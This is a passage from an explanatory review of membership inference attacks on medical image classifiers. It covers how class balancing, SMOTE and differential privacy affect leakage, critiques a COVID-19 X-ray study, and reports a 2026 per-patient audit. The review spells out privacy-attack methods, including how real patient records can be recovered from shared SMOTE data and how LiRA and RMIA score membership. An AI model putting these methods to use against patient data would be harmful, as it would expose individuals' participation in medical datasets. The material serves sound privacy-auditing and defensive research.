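The attack uses only whether the classifier's answer was right, so an advantage of 0.3 implies a generalization gap of about 30 percentage points. This suggests that the weighted networks were badly overfitted. An attack that used the networks' confidence might have ranked the methods differently, and da Silva and colleagues say that a better attack could show clearer differences between them.

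The weighted networks also had about three times as many records available, because balancing the census classes leaves only 15,682 of 47,621 people. More data should reduce overfitting, so the weighted networks' higher leakage is surprising. But if both kinds of network made the same number of passes through the data, the weighted ones also received about three times as many updates. The experiment cannot separate the effect of weighting from the effects of dataset size and training length, and neither dataset contains images. The result is a reason to test a weighted model before release, but not to assume that undersampling is safer for X-rays.

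Correcting an imbalance does not always help the attacker, as results from a related problem show. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, trained two-class models on photographs of faces with a 9:1 imbalance between demographic groups, then changed the training to make accuracy more equal across the groups. Existing attacks became less successful because the corrected models were less confident about most of their training images. But an attacker who could compare the corrected model with the original did better than before.

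That comparison could also undo the protection for discarded patients. If a hospital releases one model trained on all its X-rays and another trained after undersampling, a discarded patient is a member of the first model's training set but not the second's. Unusually high confidence from the first model on that patient's X-ray would be evidence that the patient was in the collection. Tian and colleagues did not test this case.

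### Duplicated and synthetic images

A developer can also balance the classes by enlarging the smaller one, most simply by copying each pneumonia X-ray until the class has 9,000 images. Nine copies of an X-ray affect the average training error exactly as a weight of nine does, so without differential privacy the two methods should leak similar amounts of information.

Class weights and copies have very different effects under differential privacy. Rosenblatt and colleagues show that the limit on each image's effect still holds if the developer applies the class weights before the limit, so epsilon stays the same. The limit doesn't cap the combined effect of an image's copies, because the procedure treats each copy as a separate image. Nine copies multiply epsilon by nine, which turns a strong guarantee of 1 into a nearly meaningless 9. Lau and Passerat-Palmbach also measured more leakage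 from their linear regressions as they increased duplication.

SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new records instead of copying existing ones. It picks a record from the smaller class and one of its nearest neighbours in that class (usually from the closest five), then places a new record at a random point on the straight line between them. This works for tables of measurements, but blending two chest X-rays pixel by pixel would produce something like a double exposure, so SMOTE results on tables may not apply to images.

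In *SMOTE and Mirrors*, Ganev, Nazari and colleagues (2025) tested SMOTE on eight tables with class ratios from 8.6 to 130. For each of up to 100 records from the smaller class, they trained 200 small neural networks, half with the record and half without it. Adding SMOTE raised the average attack AUC from 0.58 to 0.68. The AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.97 on solar flare data, but only from 0.54 to 0.56 on a table of six measurements taken from mammograms. Ganev and colleagues attribute the low figure for mammograms to the size of that table, which has 11,183 records.

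The danger is much greater if a hospital shares the balanced dataset itself. Every synthetic record lies between two real ones, so whenever three records fall on a line, the middle one must be synthetic. An attacker can find the real patients by removing all such records, and this worked almost perfectly on all eight tables. Sharing only the synthetic records is also unsafe, because the lines through them cross at the real records. Ganev and colleagues used these crossings to reconstruct 85% of the smaller class on average, and all of it for the mammogram measurements, with no false reconstructions.

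Estimates of SMOTE's effect on differential privacy disagree. Rosenblatt and colleagues calculate that with 25 features and one synthetic record for each real one, SMOTE can raise epsilon from 1 to 213. Lau and Passerat-Palmbach measured a smaller increase in leakage from SMOTE than from plain copies. Rosenblatt's figure is a worst case that allows for one record being the neighbour of very many others, while Lau and Passerat-Palmbach's result applies to a particular small table. A developer who needs a privacy guarantee cannot rely on the milder measurement, because a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

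A privacy-preserving version, PP-SMOTE, adds random noise to the synthetic records. Mandal and Cortesi (2025), in *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Privacy Against Membership Inference Attacks Using Privacy‑Preserving Oversampling*, report that PP-SMOTE kept attack accuracy below about 60% and the classifier's AUC above about 0.90. Even if attack accuracy averages 60%, an attacker could still identify some patients with confidence. Adding noise to the synthetic records also doesn't hide the real ones if they remain in the training set, as they do in ordinary SMOTE.

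### Undersampling to hide the make-up of a dataset

Some developers may want to conceal what proportion of their patients belongs to a certain group. A distribution inference attack tries to infer such proportions from a trained model. In *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022) tested one on models that predict a child's sex from a hand X-ray. The X-rays came from a dataset for estimating bone age, and the attack aimed to infer the share of younger children. It distinguished models trained on equal numbers of younger and older children from models trained on a different mix with 99.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

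Undersampling the more common age group before training reduced this to 59.1%, with almost no loss of accuracy in predicting sex. Oversampling worked about as well. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) proposes a newer defence, which fine-tunes the trained model on data with the complementary mix before release.

An attacker could in principle use membership inference to recover the original class ratio, which undersampling hides. Suppose the attacker knows that 90 normal patients and 90 pneumonia patients were in the hospital's original collection. A perfect attack would find all 90 pneumonia patients in the training data but only about 10 of the normal ones. The attacker could conclude that the hospital had kept one normal X-ray in nine, and that the original ratio of normal to pneumonia X-rays was 9 to 1.

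Suri and colleagues tried this with a real membership attack. It raised the success rate from 59.1% to 65.9% on the bone-age X-rays, made almost no difference on census data, and did no better than guessing on photographs of faces. The X-ray result also depended on the attacker already having a large share of the training images. Having 500 known X-rays from each age group would mean having about 15% of the training set, which the researchers call unrealistically high. They consider such attacks unlikely to work without dramatic improvements in membership inference.

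Attackers were often more successful when they, like the developer, undersampled the data for their own shadow models. Their success rate rose from 56.7% to 80.4% on the census data and from 53.7% to 64.7% on the faces, but fell to 50% on the X-rays. Hiding the proportions therefore depends partly on the attacker not knowing that the developer undersampled, which a published description of the training method would reveal.

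## What did the COVID-19 chest X-ray study that used undersampling find?

Lange, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy in Practice*, undersampled a collection of chest X-rays, trained COVID-19 classifiers on it with and without differential privacy, and ran membership inference attacks on them. They concluded that differential privacy barely reduced the attack's success. Their figures suggest another explanation, which is that their measure of attack success is well above zero even for a model that leaks nothing. The study also can't show how undersampling affected privacy, because it reports results for only one class ratio.

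Three other groups had already trained COVID-19 classifiers with differential privacy, but none had attacked them. Two offered weak guarantees, with epsilons of about 6 and 39. The third did not state its epsilon, but Lange and colleagues calculated from its settings that it could exceed 50 trillion, which would give no protection.

### Building the training set

The COVID-19 Radiography Database, a public collection that pools X-rays from several sources, contained 3,616 COVID-19 images and 10,192 normal ones, or 2.8 normal images for every COVID-19 image. Lange and colleagues kept all the COVID-19 images and a random 5,424 of the normal ones, which lowered the ratio to 1.5. They corrected for the remaining imbalance with class weights of 0.83 for normal images and 1.25 for COVID-19. Multiplying each class's size by its weight gives about 4,500 for both, so the two classes had about equal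 influence on the training loss.

Undersampling made accuracy a more informative measure. A model that labels every X-ray "normal" would be right 74% of the time at the original class ratio, but only 60% of the time at the 1.5 to 1 ratio after undersampling.

Undersampling also changed which patients' images were likely to be in the training data. Lange and colleagues first excluded 1,341 normal X-rays that also appeared in their pneumonia pre-training collection, because some models would otherwise have learned from them without privacy protection before private training began. This left 8,851 eligible normal images, of which they kept 61%. They used 80% of the remaining data for training, 5% for validation and 15% for testing. An eligible normal image therefore had a 49% chance of being in the training set (0.61 × 0.80), compared with 80% for a COVID-19 image. Someone who knows that an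 X-ray was eligible and shows COVID-19 can guess that it was in the training set and be right 80% of the time without using the model.

This difference did not distort the attack results. Lange and colleagues undersampled before they split the data, so the training and test images had the same mix of diagnoses.

### A claim about the class ratio, without the results

Lange and colleagues say that, in preliminary tests, the ratio of 1.5 improved the F1 score and lowered the privacy risk by reducing overfitting. They give no results for any other ratio. The master's thesis that preceded the study, *Privacy-Preserving Detection of COVID-19 in X-Ray Images* (Lange, 2022), doesn't either. It uses the same ratio throughout and describes tuning only the batch size, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The code is public, so other researchers could compare ratios.

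Even if the F1 score rose, the model may not have improved, because Lange and colleagues also undersampled the test set, which raises F1. The study's best classifier at an epsilon of 1 had an F1 of 72.5%, but with the same error rates it would score only about 60% on a test set with the original class ratio.

The privacy claim is more surprising, because discarding nearly half of the normal X-rays leaves less training data, which usually increases overfitting. The claim could still be true for the COVID-19 patients if undersampling helped the model recognise cases it had not been trained on. Checking this would require separate attack results for each diagnosis, which the study does not provide.

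### The attack and its results

Lange and colleagues tested 12 designs based on ResNet, a standard type of image network, with either 18 or 50 layers. Some were trained from scratch, while others were pre-trained on ImageNet or on the pneumonia X-rays. The activation function, which each unit of the network applies to its input, was the usual ReLU in half the designs and tanh in the other half. Tanh tends to work better with differentially private training. The team trained each design without privacy protection and at epsilons of 10, 1 and 0.1.

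The attacker had far more information than a real attacker would have, including all the training and test images with their diagnoses. Four types of attack used the target model's outputs for these images to learn how members differed from non-members, so they needed no shadow models. One set a threshold, and the other three used logistic regression, a small neural network, or a comparison with the most similar known outputs. Lange and colleagues ran the whole procedure 100 times, selected the strongest attack each time, and reported a 95% confidence interval for the membership advantage.

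The table shows the most accurate unprotected design and the design with the best F1 score at an epsilon of 1.

| Design | Epsilon | Accuracy | F1 | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, ReLU, pre-trained on ImageNet | No protection | 96.8% | 95.9% | 0.25–0.27 |
| | 10 | 85.5% | 79.4% | 0.25–0.27 |
| | 1 | Training failed | 0% | Not measured |
| | 0.1 | Training failed | 0% | Not measured |
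| 50 layers, tanh, pre-trained on pneumonia | No protection | 81.3% | 80.1% | 0.22–0.23 |
| | 10 | 72.0% | 72.7% | 0.21–0.23 |
| | 1 | 72.0% | 72.5% | 0.21–0.23 |
| | 0.1 | 73.0% | 69.4% | 0.21–0.23 |

The test set had about 542 COVID-19 images and 814 normal ones, so each model's error rates can be calculated from its accuracy and F1 score. The best model without privacy protection found at least 92% of the COVID-19 cases and raised a false alarm for less than 3% of the normal images. The best private model at an epsilon of 1 also found about 92% of the cases, but raised a false alarm for about 42% of the normal images. Its F1 score of 72.5% is modest, since labeling every image COVID-19 would score 57%.

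Averaged over all the designs that worked, the membership advantage was 0.23–0.25 without differential privacy and 0.20–0.22 with it, at epsilons of 1 and 0.1. Lange and colleagues call this a marginal improvement. They still recommend differential privacy in case better attacks emerge, and would choose an epsilon of 10 over no protection. In the thesis, Lange had concluded that differential privacy seemed unnecessary if membership inference was the only concern.

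The averages aren't directly comparable because they cover 12 designs without protection but only 7 at an epsilon of 1, where training failed for five of the six ReLU designs. One of those five was the 18-layer design in the table, so the study has no result under strict protection for the design with the highest measured advantage.

### Results above the proven limit

At an epsilon of 0.1, all the working COVID-19 models had a measured advantage of about 0.2. This should be impossible if the models satisfied the guarantee. Differential privacy caps the true positive rate at e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. Subtracting the false positive rate gives a limit on the membership advantage:

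advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1) × false positive rate + δ ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the limit is about 0.105, roughly half the measured value.

A stricter limit follows from applying the guarantee to the images that the attack does not flag as well:

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

This gives 0.05. The calculation of epsilon may count replacing one patient with another as two changes, a removal and an addition. Epsilon would then effectively be 0.2, but the stricter limit would still be only about 0.10.

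Lange and colleagues suggest that the limit may be unreliable here because the models' errors do not follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and the classes are unbalanced. But the derivation above requires neither Gaussian errors nor balanced classes. Yeom and colleagues did assume Gaussian errors, but in a separate analysis to predict how well one particular attack will work.

So either the test overstated the attack's success, or the training did not provide the stated guarantee. The second is possible because ResNets contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each image's features using averages over the whole batch. One image can therefore affect how the network processes the others, and the layers also store these averages without added noise. The usual privacy proof for such training doesn't cover either effect, so the true epsilon may have been higher than 0.1.

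A faulty guarantee is a less convincing explanation for the results on MNIST, the set of handwritten digits that Lange and colleagues used for comparison. Some of the private 50-layer networks learned almost nothing. At an epsilon of 0.1, two of them were right 10.9% and 9.5% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits. The attacks' measured advantages against them were still 0.15–0.17 and 0.14–0.16. A network can leak information through its probabilities even when its answers are wrong, but it is hard to see how these networks could have memorized enough of the 60,000 training images to produce those advantages.

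Results from the accurate digit models support the same conclusion. One unprotected network classified 99.5% of the test images correctly, so its generalization gap was at most half a percentage point. An attacker who only checked whether its answers were right would gain an advantage of at most 0.005, but the measured advantage was 0.19–0.21. A more sophisticated attack could also detect differences in confidence, but the measured advantage is remarkably close to that for networks that had learned almost nothing.

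Lange and colleagues left the networks with very low F1 scores out of their graphs, reasoning that poor performance reduces leakage disproportionately. But these networks are the study's closest equivalent to a control group, and their results suggest that the leakage measurement has a minimum of about 0.15.

### How choosing the best result can create a floor

Suppose an attack assigns random scores to 200 members and 200 non-members. Its average advantage is zero if the threshold is fixed in advance, but about 0.06 if the tester picks the threshold with the largest advantage on those 400 images. If the tester also picks the best of four unrelated random attacks, the average rises to about 0.10. If the tester runs the four attacks separately on each of ten digits, with 200 members and 200 non-members per digit, and keeps the best of the 40 results, the average is about 0.14. Repeating the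 procedure 100 times makes this average more precise but does not bring it closer to zero.

Lange and colleagues chose the best of their four attacks in each run, but they don't say how they set the thresholds. In the thesis, Lange also ran the attack separately on each class, and on correctly and incorrectly classified images, to find the most successful version. The later study used the same software library but doesn't mention these subsets.

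The size of the floor depends on how many images each result is based on. If each result used all 1,356 test images and as many training images, choosing the threshold afterwards would add only about 0.02 for a single attack. The confidence intervals suggest that each result used far fewer images. They are typically about 0.02 wide, which for an average of 100 runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.05 for individual results. With a fixed threshold, chance alone would produce that much variation with 200 members and 200 non-members, but no more than about 0.02 with 1,356 of each. Random differences in how the attacks were trained could also have contributed to the variation, so it gives only a rough indication of the number of images.

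The attacks may also have overfitted. An attack that learns from known members and non-members will look more successful than it is if the tester evaluates it on the same images. Lange and colleagues don't say whether they held back some images to test the attacks.

Lange's thesis provides a partial check because it reports the attack AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, as an equivalent epsilon. For an unprotected 50-layer COVID-19 model pre-trained on ImageNet, this epsilon converts back to an AUC of only 0.53–0.54. The later study measured an advantage of 0.25–0.26 for a model of the same design, which would normally imply an AUC of at least 0.62. The later study's use of four attacks may explain some of the difference, as may the choice of threshold.

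The AUC had the same problem. At an epsilon of 0.1, it should be no higher than 0.525, but it was 0.53–0.55 for all three models that Lange tested at that level. Choosing the most successful subset of images could have caused this.

The two studies also had different results on MNIST. In the thesis, training with an epsilon of 1 reduced the AUC from about 0.71 to 0.55 on average, whereas the later study found almost no change in the advantage. The high AUC without protection may come from a small subset of the images. The MNIST model with the highest AUC misclassified only about 90 of the 10,000 test images, so an attack on the misclassified images alone would have included few non-members. Whatever the reason, the apparent benefit of differential privacy depended heavily on how the researchers tested it.

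### Did privacy protection help?

If the floor is around 0.2 for the COVID-19 models, most of them were already close to it without protection, so differential privacy could not have lowered the measured advantage much further. The small drop in the averages could then represent a large part of the leakage that these attacks could detect. Subtracting 0.2 from each result would not measure leakage accurately, though, because choosing the best result raises the score of a random attack more than that of an attack that finds a real difference between members and non-members.

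One result supports Lange and colleagues' interpretation. The attack's advantage against the 18-layer model pre-trained on ImageNet was 0.25–0.27 both without protection and at an epsilon of 10. If this was above the floor, the weak privacy guarantee did not reduce the leakage. That would fit the theory, since an epsilon of 10 allows an almost perfect attack.

In a later study by Lange, Heykeroth and Rahm, LiRA reached an AUC of 0.64 against an unprotected COVID-19 classifier with the same class ratio and about as many training images as the one in the 2023 study. This is evidence that such classifiers leak some membership information. The flat results in the 2023 study therefore do not show that these models are safe without protection, or that strict protection fails.

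A simple control would measure the floor directly. The tester takes images the model has never seen, randomly labels half of them "members", and runs the same four attacks, selecting thresholds and subsets in the same way. Any average advantage above zero must come from the test itself. The groups need to be the same size as in the real test, because smaller groups produce a higher floor.

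## How much do current medical imaging classifiers leak about individual patients?

Small imaging classifiers leak almost nothing about most patients but a great deal about a few. The main evidence is a 2026 audit by Knolle and colleagues, which measured each patient's risk separately, whereas the COVID-19 study and most others averaged the risk over all patients. The share of patients exposed depends heavily on the model, and on skin images it ranged from none to about one in ten.

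### Seven datasets, 200 models for each

Knolle and colleagues trained classifiers on five image datasets, one electrocardiogram dataset (PTB-XL), and one dataset of emergency-department records (MIMIC-IV-ED). The table describes the image datasets. The diagnostic AUC measures how well a classifier separates patients with a condition from those without it, averaged over several conditions or categories. It measures the classifier's usefulness and is separate from the attack AUC.

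| Collection | Images | Patients | What the classifier predicts | Diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 224,313 | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions | 0.89 |
| MIMIC-CXR, chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 | The same 14 conditions | 0.85 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k, skin images | 16,523 | Unknown | Benign tumour, malignant tumour or neither | 0.87 |
| FairVision, retinal scans | 28,542 | 28,542 | Healthy, or one of six categories of eye disease | 0.82 |
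| EMBED, mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 | Four levels of breast density | 0.94 |

For each collection, the team trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. Every image was in the training data of 100 models and missing from the other 100, so the team could compare the two groups of models on each image.

The data were divided by patient because an earlier attempt to divide them by image gave scores that were too low. Suppose a woman contributes four similar mammograms and a model trains on three of them. The model may be almost as confident about the fourth as if it had trained on it too, so comparing its confidence on training and held-out images would miss the leak.

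The team also tried to limit overfitting by training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images, penalizing large parameter values, and keeping the version of each model that generalized best. The models came within a few percentage points of published results, although the team trained each one on only half of the data.

To save computing time, Knolle and colleagues used small networks with about 1.5 million parameters and shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels. They estimate that repeating all their experiments would still take about 900 hours on one A100 data-centre processor. Both choices probably lowered the leakage, as the results for larger models suggest. Training on half of the patients probably raised it a little. Under the square-root relation that Tobaben and colleagues found, halving the size of every class would multiply the attack's average advantage by about 1.4.

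### From one image to one patient

The audit scores each image by how far training on it shifts the model's confidence. The team converted the confidences to logits, as in LiRA, and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ for the 100 models that trained on the image ("in") and for the 100 that did not ("out"). The attack AUC for that image is

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Means of 3 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 give 0.92, as in the earlier LiRA example.

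Knolle and colleagues describe an AUC of 0.95 or more as near-perfect, but at the lower end of that range, an attacker who must avoid false positives could still miss most of the models that trained on an image. When the standard deviations are equal, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to means 2.33 standard deviations apart. An attacker who sets the threshold halfway between the means would be right 88% of the time, but one who tolerates a false positive rate of only 0.1% would recognise 22% of the models that trained on the image. At an AUC of 0.99, that share rises to 58%.

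A patient with several images receives the highest of their scores, because recognising one image is enough to identify the patient as a member.

This rule tends to give higher scores to patients with many images. Part of the effect is real, because someone with twenty mammograms is more likely to have an unusual one. The rest is a statistical artefact, because each score contains random error and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. With 100 models in each group, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.04. Women in EMBED have 18 or 19 mammograms on average. If none of a woman's 18 mammograms leaked anything and the errors were independent, her highest score would still average about 0.57.

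Chance cannot explain the extreme scores. A score of 0.95 is 11 standard errors above 0.5, and even the highest of 360,000 scores from images that leaked nothing would be only about 0.69. The formula printed in the paper, which apparently contains a misprint, gives a larger standard error of 0.076, but 0.95 would still be almost six standard errors above 0.5.

The rule also has no effect on the skin and retinal results. FairVision has one scan per patient, and Knolle and colleagues treated each skin image as a separate patient because Fitzpatrick 17k has no patient identifiers. If some of those images come from the same people, the skin scores are probably too low, for the same reason that the scores were too low when the team first divided the data by image.

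The highest score is an optimistic measure of a real attacker's success because it assumes that the attacker has the patient's most revealing image. An attacker with 18 images could flag the patient if any of them crosses the threshold, but a false positive rate of 0.1% per image could then become as much as 1.8% per patient.

### Near guessing on average

Knolle and colleagues also ran the standard test, which pools the results for all records. They used LiRA with 190 reference models against ten target models for each dataset, and the AUCs were close to those of random guessing. In every dataset, however, the scores for individual patients showed that a small group of them was at much higher risk.

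An attack can expose some patients even when its average performance is close to chance. Carlini and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses for everyone else. In a dataset the size of CheXpert, it would completely expose about 65 people, yet the average of the individual AUCs would be 0.5005, which no realistic test could distinguish from 0.5.

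The paper is only partly convincing when it argues that reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, does not solve the problem. In the same example, an attack allowed to flag one non-member in 10,000 would find about 0.11% of members, 11 times the rate for guessing. A tester with enough non-members would notice this, but would not learn which patients are exposed or whether they have anything in common. An audit needs scores for individuals to show that. Knolle and colleagues want audits to report results for each patient, or for each record if the data contain no patient identifiers. According to their university, TUM (2026), they want developers to assess new models at this level before release.

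Earlier attacks on medical image classifiers had already done better than chance. Hamidouche and colleagues reached about 60% against an overfitted retinal classifier, and Lange, Heykeroth and Rahm reached an AUC of 0.64 against a COVID-19 classifier. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* therefore exaggerates the contrast with the 2026 audit when it says that earlier studies had found these attacks no better than chance. The audit adds that a low average, even when correct, does not mean every patient is protected.

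Some patients also remained exposed in the tests with incomplete records mentioned in the first section. For some emergency-department patients, the basic details were enough, and these made up only 20 of the 64 features. A standard electrocardiogram records the heart from 12 angles, called leads, and for some patients a single lead was enough for a high score. Tonekaboni and colleagues observe that membership inference becomes far more concerning if it succeeds with much less information about the person. The experiment did not cover the equivalent for images, such as a cropped X-ray or a compressed copy from a phone.

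### Larger models expose more patients

To study the effect of model size, Knolle and colleagues trained larger networks on the skin images and CheXpert. Some were wide residual networks (WRN), a larger version of the network in the main audit. Others were vision transformers (ViT), which divide an image into square patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. The table shows the results for the skin images, and its last column gives the shares as approximate numbers of images.

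| Model | Image size in pixels | Share of images with an attack AUC of 0.95 or more | Approximate number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-2, as in the main audit | 64 × 64 | None | 0 |
| WRN-40-4 | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 | 16 |
| ViT-B/16 | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 | 1,600 |

The largest increase in leakage, a hundredfold, came between two versions of the same transformer, one of which used images with twice the height and width. Larger images barely change the number of parameters, so model size alone cannot explain the increase. A sharper image contains more detail unique to one patient, such as the exact outline of a mole, which gives the model more to memorize. Many clinical classifiers use images much larger than 128 × 128 pixels and could leak even more, but two image sizes are too few to predict how much.

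Knolle and colleagues lacked the computing power to tune training settings for each model, so they used the settings tuned for the smallest network on all of them. This weakens the comparison, because settings that prevent a small network from overfitting may not work as well for a transformer. A developer who tuned the transformer properly might expose fewer than one patient in ten.

Leakage also depends on the dataset. The skin images come from two online dermatology atlases, which probably contain more striking and unusual cases than a clinic would normally see. On CheXpert, which has almost 14 times as many images, leakage also increased with model size, but the attack was consistently less successful. The one-in-ten figure is therefore a reason for concern about large models trained on small, varied datasets, but a poor estimate for chest X-ray classifiers in general.

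Knolle and colleagues interpret the trend as support for Feldman's theory that a model has to memorize rare cases to diagnose them well. They conclude that some trade-off between privacy and performance is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. The skin results fit this explanation, since the larger models leaked more but were also much better at diagnosis. The CheXpert results fit it less well. The vision transformers were worse than the residual networks at diagnosing those X-rays, probably because pre-training on everyday photographs helps less with greyscale medical images. A hospital that chose a transformer for this task would get more leakage and a worse classifier. Even if the trade-off is inevitable for the best possible model, a developer can still avoid leakage that does not improve diagnosis.

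This fits the paper's practical advice to consider carefully whether a larger model's improvement in performance is necessary. TUM warns that the problem could become significantly worse in the coming years, because the most capable models are also the most vulnerable. A worsening trend is plausible, but the evidence on medical images comes from two datasets and a few network designs.

### Which patients are most exposed

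To find out which patients are most exposed, Knolle and colleagues compared the make-up of the 1% of records with the highest attack AUC in a dataset with that of the whole dataset. In EMBED, images with findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common in the most exposed 1% as in the whole dataset, an overrepresentation of 1,179%.

These percentages are easier to interpret as a risk within each kind of image. The most exposed group is by definition 1% of all images, so if a kind of image is 12.8 times overrepresented in that group, about 12.8% of those images are in it. The table applies the same conversion to the other kinds of image for which the paper gives figures.

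| Dataset and group | Change relative to the whole dataset | Share of the group's records among the most exposed 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, finding suspicious for cancer | +1,179% | 12.8% |
| Mammograms, extremely dense breasts | +755% | 8.6% |
| Mammograms, almost entirely fatty breasts | +90% | 1.9% |
| Mammograms, benign finding | +60% | 1.6% |
| Emergency records, patients with Medicaid insurance | +126% | 2.3% |
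| Emergency records, Black patients | +31% | 1.3% |
| Emergency records, patients with cancer | +18% | 1.2% |

Most mammograms with suspicious findings are therefore outside the most exposed 1%. The figures are also relative to the dataset, so they do not give the attack AUC for any of these patients.

The mammography models learned to predict only breast density, and their training data did not label tumours. The exposure of extremely dense breasts resembles the earlier results on small classes, because this is one of the four categories the model predicts and relatively few women belong to it. Suspicious findings are not a class in the training data, so class size does not explain their exposure. A likely explanation is that a suspicious mass makes a mammogram look unlike others of the same density, so the model has to learn that image separately to classify it. If so, balancing the four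 density categories by undersampling would not remove the disparity, because suspicious images would be just as rare within each category.

A membership inference attack would not normally reveal a woman's cancer to an attacker, because her mammogram already shows the finding and EMBED's data come from ordinary screening and diagnosis at four hospital sites in Atlanta. The disparity would matter more if the same kind of model were trained on data from a cancer clinic or a drug trial.

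Group size seems to explain some of the differences but not all of them. For each group, Knolle and colleagues calculated a Pearson residual,

(O − E) / √E

where O is the number of the group's records among the most exposed 1% and E is the number expected from its share of the dataset. If 10 records are expected and 128 appear, the residual is about 37. Large positive residuals occurred mostly in groups that supplied less than 20% of a dataset. Across all groups, however, the correlation between size and residual was only weak to moderate.

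The statistical tests behind these comparisons probably overstate the certainty of the mammography results because they treat each image as independent evidence. The most exposed 1% of EMBED is about 3,500 images, and a woman with an unusual breast may have contributed twenty of them. Counting women instead of images would make the comparison more reliable. Knolle and colleagues also caution that differences in breast density probably distort the comparison between racial groups in EMBED.

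Researchers found that leakage from chest X-ray classifiers differed between racial groups. A radiologist could not have predicted these differences from the images, because human experts cannot readily tell the groups apart on an X-ray. A hospital that checks only the groups it can see, such as patients with a rare diagnosis, may therefore miss other groups at risk.

### The attack on two public chest X-ray models

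The 200-model audit shows how much information a model's confidence contains, but no attacker would run it. Knolle and colleagues therefore also tried an attack that doesn't require the attacker to train any models. They tested it on two classifiers, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR, both from TorchXRayVision, an open-source library of chest X-ray models. The attack's only reference model was a third classifier from the same library, trained on the PadChest collection.

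The attack used the offline version of RMIA and compared each target X-ray with 500 X-rays chosen at random from the list of images under attack. Because the comparison images came from that list, the target model received only one query per image. An attacker can run this attack on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

The test set contained 25,000 X-rays each from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. In the attack on each model, X-rays from the collection used to train it served as members, and those from the other collection served as non-members. The attack AUC was 0.61 for the CheXpert model and 0.65 for the MIMIC-CXR model.

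The members came from one hospital and the non-members from another, which makes these figures hard to interpret. Swapping the roles of the two collections rules out one simple objection, that CheXpert images are merely easier for every model. In that case, the attack would score above 0.5 on the CheXpert model and below 0.5 on the MIMIC-CXR model, but it scored above 0.5 on both.

The exchange does not rule out another explanation. A model trained on one hospital's X-rays may be more confident about any X-ray from that hospital, even one it has never seen, because it has learned how the hospital's scans look and how its images are usually labeled. Dividing by the PadChest model's confidence would not correct for this, since that model is not specially adapted to either hospital. In principle, AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65 could arise even if neither model had memorized any patients. A better test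 would compare the target model's training X-rays with others from the same hospital that it was not trained on.

Knolle and colleagues consider this mixture realistic. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues defend a similar design in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026), an audit of models for electrocardiograms. They argue that it is a meaningful privacy risk if an attacker can tell that a recording comes from an institution that contributed data. That may be true when the recording's origin is unknown, but someone who has a patient's X-ray often already knows which hospital took it. They want to know whether this patient, rather than another patient at that hospital, was in the training data. The attack on the public models does not answer that question.

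The study's audit found some patients with near-perfect scores, but it used 100 models trained with each patient's images and 100 trained without them to estimate the two bell curves. The attack on the public models needed almost no resources, but its results, averaged over 50,000 X-rays, were modest. Neither experiment shows that an attacker with few resources can pick out a particular patient with near certainty, although the audit suggests that some patients would be much easier targets than the average implies.

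### What differential privacy did for the most exposed patients

Knolle and colleagues retrained the mammography and electrocardiogram models with differential privacy at several values of epsilon. Patients' attack scores fell as the limit on epsilon tightened, including the scores of the most exposed patients. This is better evidence than the COVID-19 study's because the audit starts with patients whose leakage is clearly detectable and tracks how their scores change.

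The results also show why it matters whom the guarantee covers. The guarantee in this experiment limited the effect of one record. If δ is small enough to ignore, such a guarantee caps the attack AUC for that record at

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At an epsilon of 1, the cap is 0.73. A patient with three images may influence the model three times, so the effective epsilon for that patient can be as high as 3, which raises the cap to 0.95. For a woman with 18 mammograms, there is practically no cap. Knolle and colleagues calculated tighter caps from the exact amount of noise used in training, but these also applied to single records.

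In most of the experiments, no patient's score exceeded the cap for a single record, even though many patients had contributed several. At an epsilon of 1, some scores did exceed it. This does not show that the method failed, because the guarantee did not extend that cap to patients with several records. Random error may also have contributed, since a patient's score is the highest of many noisy scores and a strict cap is close to 0.5. The paper concludes that developers who want to protect everyone need to apply the limit to all of a patient's records together, and that blocking the attack requires stricter protection than earlier work had suggested.

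### Explanations, image generators and foundation models

Some diagnostic systems can explain their results as well as give a probability, and an explanation could give an attacker extra information. Lucieri, Dengel and Ahmed (2023), in *Translating theory into practice*, tested this on classifiers for skin lesions and diabetic retinopathy, using three network designs. The explanations included heat maps of the pixels that influenced the diagnosis, and measures of how far the diagnosis depended on concepts a doctor would recognise, such as a particular colour, shape or texture.

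In the baseline setting, concept-based explanations made the models up to 16% more vulnerable than heat maps did, but the additional risk was negligible in more realistic attacks. Lucieri and colleagues also found that differential privacy failed to stop the attack under some conditions and could even make it more successful. This seems to contradict the mammography results, but it can happen when epsilon is large, because differential privacy limits the maximum leakage and doesn't ensure that leakage will fall below its original level.

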